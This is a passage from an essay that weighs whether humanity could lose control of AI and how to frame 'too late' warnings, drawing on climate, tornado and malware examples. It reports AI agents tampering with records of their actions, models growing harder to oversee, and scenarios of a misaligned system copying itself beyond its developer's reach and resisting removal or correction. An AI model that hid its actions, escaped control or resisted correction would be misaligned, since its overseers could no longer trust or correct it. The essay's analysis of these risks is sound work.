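Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known harm. An optimist can say that the companies are catching problems while they are still small. But a count of incidents, like a list of rediscovered species, leaves out whatever nobody has found. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that some of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face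 attack tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Optimists and skeptics disagree about whether the visible incidents are typical or only the clumsiest.

The largest disagreement is over whether a misaligned AI would resist correction. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did not need to care about their own survival to carry it out. Even Mowshowitz, a pessimist, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He doubts that this will last, and criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to improve along with AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems to become harder to correct as they become more capable, which success with weaker systems cannot rule out.

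The owners of an AI system can still switch it off. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September. A system behaved badly and its owners stopped to deal with it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Pessimists agree that people can turn off a system that runs only in its developer's data centre, but they think a more capable one might be running elsewhere by the time anyone tried.

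More people are working on remedies than before, and AI systems now help them. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. They also warn that people may lose the skill to spot mistakes in the research as they do less of it themselves, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee AI. Whether this route to recovery stays open may therefore depend on whether researchers can trust the AI systems they work with.

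Nobody can produce evidence in advance for a remedy that nobody expects. Still, faster research could speed up remedies as well as dangers, and in a mostly digital field such as computer security, the remedies might keep pace. In biology, remedies are at a disadvantage. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. A remedy for misaligned AI may have to exist before the emergency, as Borlaug's wheat did.

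### "Once such a system has spread, it cannot be removed"

It is useful to apply the five questions to this claim because the rest of the pessimistic case depends on it so heavily. The claim is vague. "Spread" presumably means that the system is running on computers its developers don't control. "Removed" could mean deleting every copy, or only enough copies to end the danger. Chan and colleagues say that more capable systems might form "persistent, difficult-to-contain networks", which is much weaker than saying that containing them would be impossible.

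The claim that recovery is impossible assumes that the system will always spread faster than people can remove it. Suppose it has reached 600,000 computers, as many as the Mirai botnet did, and the number of copies would grow by 10% a day without any clean-up. If defenders remove 15% a day, the number shrinks by 5% a day and the last copy disappears in under nine months. If they remove only 8% a day, the number grows by 2% a day and doubles every five weeks. Defenders facing a fixed program can keep improving until they remove copies faster than it spreads. A capable AI might respond to their improvements, so the claim is much stronger for a superhuman system than for any that exists now.

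Hardware also limits the spread. Mirai infected devices such as cameras and routers, which are far too weak to run a large AI model. The machines that can run one are fewer, and most belong to organisations that look after them, though smaller models can run on less powerful machines.

Nobody has had to remove such a system yet, so the diagnosis is untested. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of a virus that uses AI models to spread between computers. This is evidence that the danger is real, but a prototype in researchers' hands cannot show that defenders would fail. That no AI has ever taken over is weak evidence against the danger, mostly because no AI has been capable of it and partly because of observer selection.

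The history of ordinary malware suggests that a program can stop being a serious threat without being removed from every computer. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and was still on some neglected computers more than ten years later, long after it had stopped being a serious threat. A prediction in 2008 that Conficker would never disappear would have been nearly right, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the worm could not be beaten.

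If companies wrongly believed that removing the system was hopeless and stopped cleaning their machines, the system would stay. Its survival would seem to confirm their belief, and nobody would learn whether a determined effort could have removed it.

For a system with roughly today's abilities, the claim is probably true of every last copy but unproven for the danger as a whole. It could be true of both if the system were much more capable than its opponents, but that depends on the assumption that the system can outmatch every defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

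### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP pays for labour.

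If AI does the work more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to care what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could vote for laws to protect their position, but companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't.

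None of this requires misaligned AI of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It could happen even if every system did just what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems is not enough, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

The loss might also be hard to notice. In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms through shares or government payments but have less and less say over the economy. In the harsher version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. By that time, according to Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

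The word "effectively" matters here because going back may still be possible at a price. Suppose ten insurers each replace staff who cost $30 million a year with AI that costs $10 million, and then cut their premiums. If only one insurer rehired its staff, it would have to find another $20 million a year and would soon lose its customers. If all ten rehired together, premiums would rise, but none of them would need to go bankrupt.

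Unlike in a takeover, nothing intelligent is trying to stop the insurers. They lack an agreement, and governments know how to impose one. But returning gets harder with time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon do, so after twenty years the insurers might find nobody to hire. A country that wanted its doctors or engineers back would need to train a new generation, perhaps with few experienced people left to teach it.

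Cruel or badly run states have often collapsed or changed course, but this history is less reassuring about misaligned AI than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that all these states depended on human labour and cooperation, which people could withhold. A state that needed neither would be less exposed to strikes and desertion.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that the gradual scenarios share, but this assumption is questionable. Mass unemployment would probably provoke strikes, bans and new taxes while people still had the votes to get them, and any of these could slow that progress. But if the benefits arrived first and the losses came slowly, people might never be angry enough at any one time to force such measures.

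Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary, because more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI and telling it what to do. They take diffuse harms such as inequality and concentrated power seriously, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that their original essay should have made clearer that resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt, matters for these slow harms as well as for catastrophes.

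Labour's share of GDP would help to show who is right. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. If it fell a long way, people might still have their votes and shareholdings, but the economy would depend much less on their work, and Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence has protected people until now.

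## Weigh the harm of declaring too early against declaring too late

Someone who thinks people are losing control of AI has to decide when to say so and how strongly. Speaking too early or too late can do harm, but the balance of those harms is different for a verdict that control has been lost than for a warning that it could be.

For the indebted town, a false verdict could cost $12 million, if the council drops a sale that would have worked. Withholding a true one could cost $4 million, if the council spends its last money on a hopeless rescue. Let *q* be the probability that nothing can help. Announcing the verdict does less expected harm only if

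q × 4 > (1 − q) × 12

so *q* has to be above 75%. If the thing at risk is worth 1,000 times as much as the effort to save it, *q* has to be above 99.9%.

Warnings need much less certainty. If selling the waterworks early would cost the town $1 million and prevent $12 million of damage, the sale is worthwhile whenever the chance of default is above about 8%. Most warnings issued at that level would prove unnecessary, but the treasurer would still be right to issue them. So it usually makes sense to warn early and wait longer before declaring a point of no return.

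This arithmetic is based on the assumptions that people give up when told it is too late and that they keep listening after a false alarm. Researchers have tested both.

### What people do when they hear that it is too late

The climate scientist Michael Mann wrote in 2021 that "doomism" had arguably become a greater threat to climate action than denial. *I have no future*, a comment article in a research journal, also argues that despair undermines action. This claim is plausible, but neither Mann nor the article tested it in an experiment.

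*Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* describes an experiment in which some participants read information that made climate change seem intractable, while others read something neutral. The first group was then more reluctant to do something climate-friendly, although the two groups didn't differ significantly on the related attitudes the researchers measured. The researchers called this preliminary evidence of cause and effect.

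Much bigger studies have tested gloomy messages, which are not quite the same as hopeless ones. UVA Darden's *Study Unearths Ways to Bolster Global Climate Awareness and Climate Action* describes an experiment with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. People who read facts about the harm climate change does were 12% more likely to share pro-environmental messages on social media. But none of the 11 messages tested made people more willing to support a tree-planting scheme, and some made them less willing.

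Other studies have also found it easier to change what people think than what they do. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy* summarises an experiment on 13,000 Americans in which climate messages changed beliefs but not donations. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They note that people may not act because they think it will make no difference. They compared 17 ways of encouraging action, and the best was getting people to think about their own future and that of people they care about, according to Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate change is happening, but most don’t act. Why?* (2025).

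A year later, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested a vivid version of this idea on 1,654 American parents. Some read an AI-generated letter that seemed to come from their own child in the future, some read one from an unnamed future person, and the rest read a factual climate report. Both letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

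Good news can also discourage action. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported that telling people about progress in cutting emissions made them less motivated to do anything about climate change.

*Wired to fail* (2026) is designed to address the question more directly. Its participants read a text saying that human psychology makes climate inaction natural, a text about cases in which people successfully mobilised, or an unrelated text. The researchers then measure fatalism and the belief that people can achieve something together. This would test for a self-fulfilling verdict better than studies about alarming facts do.

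"Too late" messages probably discourage some people, but the evidence is thin, and any single message seems to change behaviour very little. These experiments also tested how the public responds to messages about climate, so they cannot show how a statement like Amodei's, that slowing AI was untenable, affects the rival companies that would have to cooperate in a slowdown.

### What people do after false alarms

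Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4–11%.

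This is strong but indirect evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths. Casualty figures don't record who heard a warning and ignored it, and areas with many false alarms may have been more dangerous for some other reason.

If forecasters only warn less often to reduce false alarms, they will miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have raised their threshold for a warning while their skill has stayed the same, so they issue fewer false alarms but miss more storms and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still has merit.

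LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the same trade-off on 354 students, each of whom managed the roads of an imaginary town for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised the students, but it used a different threshold for each group. The costs in the last column follow from the other figures:

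| Computer advises salt if the chance of freezing is at least | Nights it advises salt | Share that are false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The advice that cost the least was wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Someone who looked only at the computer's false alarms would have chosen the 40% threshold, which missed most of the freezing nights.

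LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how well the students decided or how often they followed the advice.

Telling students the probability of freezing helped more. Among those with the 20% threshold, the average expected cost of a decision fell from about $1,050 to $991, compared with a lowest possible cost of $920. Their compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20, where 1 means they followed the advice no more than students who never saw it.

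People can also forgive false alarms. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. LeClerc also cites a study in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could see what had caused them. Exaggeration doesn't guarantee obedience. In 2008 officials warned people in the path of Hurricane Ike that they faced "certain death", but 40% of those under evacuation orders stayed.

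However, seeing a probability can make people less cautious. In earlier rounds of the salting experiment, when the chance of freezing was about 17–23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a 20% chance was too low to justify the expense.

Warnings about AI face the same difficulty, because a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance that none occurs. In September 2026, Altman tried to address this by telling the UN Security Council that it didn't matter whether people put the risk at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, since none of these was "remotely acceptable" (Bryant, 2026, *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*). The difference matters even if he is right that all three risks are too high, because a 10% risk justifies spending up to a hundred times as much on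 prevention as a 0.1% risk does.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry has since made a similar accusation, dismissing Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". But the essay had urged Washington to impede China, so the ministry had reasons to dislike it that were unrelated to whether earlier warnings had proved accurate.

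The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In February 2019 OpenAI announced it but published only a small version, and news outlets reported that the full version might be too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's announcement was much milder than the headlines. The company worried that people would use the program to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online, but it did not predict any deaths. It called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It then published larger versions in stages, and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

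The critics are right that GPT-2 proved fairly harmless. OpenAI can't claim that withholding the model prevented a disaster, because none followed when it eventually published the model. But the delay did little harm, lasted nine months and ended once the evidence was available, so it could have been a sensible precaution even though it proved unnecessary.

Many of the other supposed false alarms were requests rather than predictions. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, without saying that the next such system would be fatal. Geoffrey Hinton did predict that year that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, but nobody can call that prediction wrong before 2043.

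Safety advocates have a weaker defence of the rules they have proposed. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, proposed strict controls on a class of models starting at 10²³ training operations, a level that published models had already passed. People who remember such proposals may reasonably discount the next one, even though this one was not a failed forecast. The accusation is therefore weak as a count of wrong predictions, but it better describes why some listeners have grown tired.

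The economics commentator Martin Wolf made the opposite case in *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 21 September 2026), arguing that slowing AI innovation is the right decision, though a hard one practically and politically. The title points to a difference between AI and tornadoes. Forecasters who are right about one tornado earn trust that saves lives in the next. If an AI catastrophe were irreversible, the people who had warned of it would have no later chance to use the trust they had earned.

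This is a good reason not to insist on proof before acting. But it doesn't help us decide which warnings to believe, because it applies equally to any irreversible disaster someone can imagine, including those with no evidence behind them.

### Deadlines and small forecasts

In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "12 years" to save the planet. In 2019, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued that setting such a deadline was dangerous. They feared that people would become cynical or lose heart when it passed, and that governments might use it to justify drastic measures.

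Robert Kopp and colleagues also argued in 2024 that talk of "tipping points" confuses people and can distract them from urgent action. Other climate scientists, such as Tim Lenton, defend the term because abrupt, self-sustaining changes are among the worst climate risks, and a warning that left them out would understate the danger.

The West Antarctic glaciers may have a threshold, but warming as a whole has none in 2030, and every tenth of a degree avoided after that date will still help. A deadline is useful if something happens on that date. For example, the town's bonds fall due on 1 June. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, so anyone who wants the company to meet some condition first has a real date to work to. The claim that "we have until 2030 to get AI right" isn't tied to any such event.

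Rode and Fischbeck, who counted the 48 expired climate forecasts, advise scientists in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* to make frequent, short-term forecasts of many different quantities and to state the uncertainty of each. People can then learn how far to trust the forecaster before the big predictions come. About 43% of the predictions Rode and Fischbeck collected mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

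They also want forecasters to separate an event from its consequences. The sea may rise as predicted without flooding a city, because people build defences. If a scientist predicted both the rise and the flood in one sentence, the lack of a flood may seem to discredit the sea-level forecast too. Similarly, someone can be right about how capable AI will be in 2028 and wrong that it will cause a disaster.

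A forecaster can quickly build a record of small forecasts. Suppose listeners think a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, and so right 80% of the time, or to be guessing between two equally likely answers. If seven of the first eight forecasts come true, the probability that the forecaster is skilled rises to about 91%. A safety researcher could publish eight forecasts for the next three months, for example about how often new models will try to hide a forbidden action in a standard test. Even Tetlock's experts did no better than chance a few years ahead, so success at three months is weaker evidence about the next ten years, though still better evidence than a confident tone.

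### How to word a verdict

Anyone who declares that it is too late, or soon will be, should state the outcome, the options they think are lost, the probability, an observation that would change their mind, and a date for reviewing the claim.

Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made headlines by writing that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Bryant reports. "Could" might mean a chance of one in a million or nine in ten, and the decade might end in December 2029 or December 2030. The sentence doesn't mention what would stop people from preventing the disaster, and nobody would be alive to confirm the forecast if it came true.

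With invented figures, which are not Coxon's, the claim might become:

> Unless developers change how they train and secure their models, there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill nearly everyone before 1 January 2031. The most likely first step is a misaligned system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Once a system more capable than its human opponents has done that, there is an 80% chance that switching off the original, blocking its network access and deleting the copies will all fail. Until then, better security and slower development can still prevent it. If independent testers try for six months and cannot get any leading model to escape from a realistic closed network and keep running for 30 days, the 10% estimate should fall to 5%. These figures are due for review on 1 December 2027.

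Even readers who disagree with every number in this version can tell what they are disagreeing about. The escape is included partly because people would survive to record it. The fourth sentence tells readers what they can still do, which matters if hopelessness discourages action. The students on the icy roads did best when they had both advice and a probability.

The rewritten claim is also too long for a headline. Journalists will shorten it, much as Humphrey dropped the "may" from Carter's farewell address. Most will keep only the first sentence, so that sentence needs to include the condition, the probability and the date.
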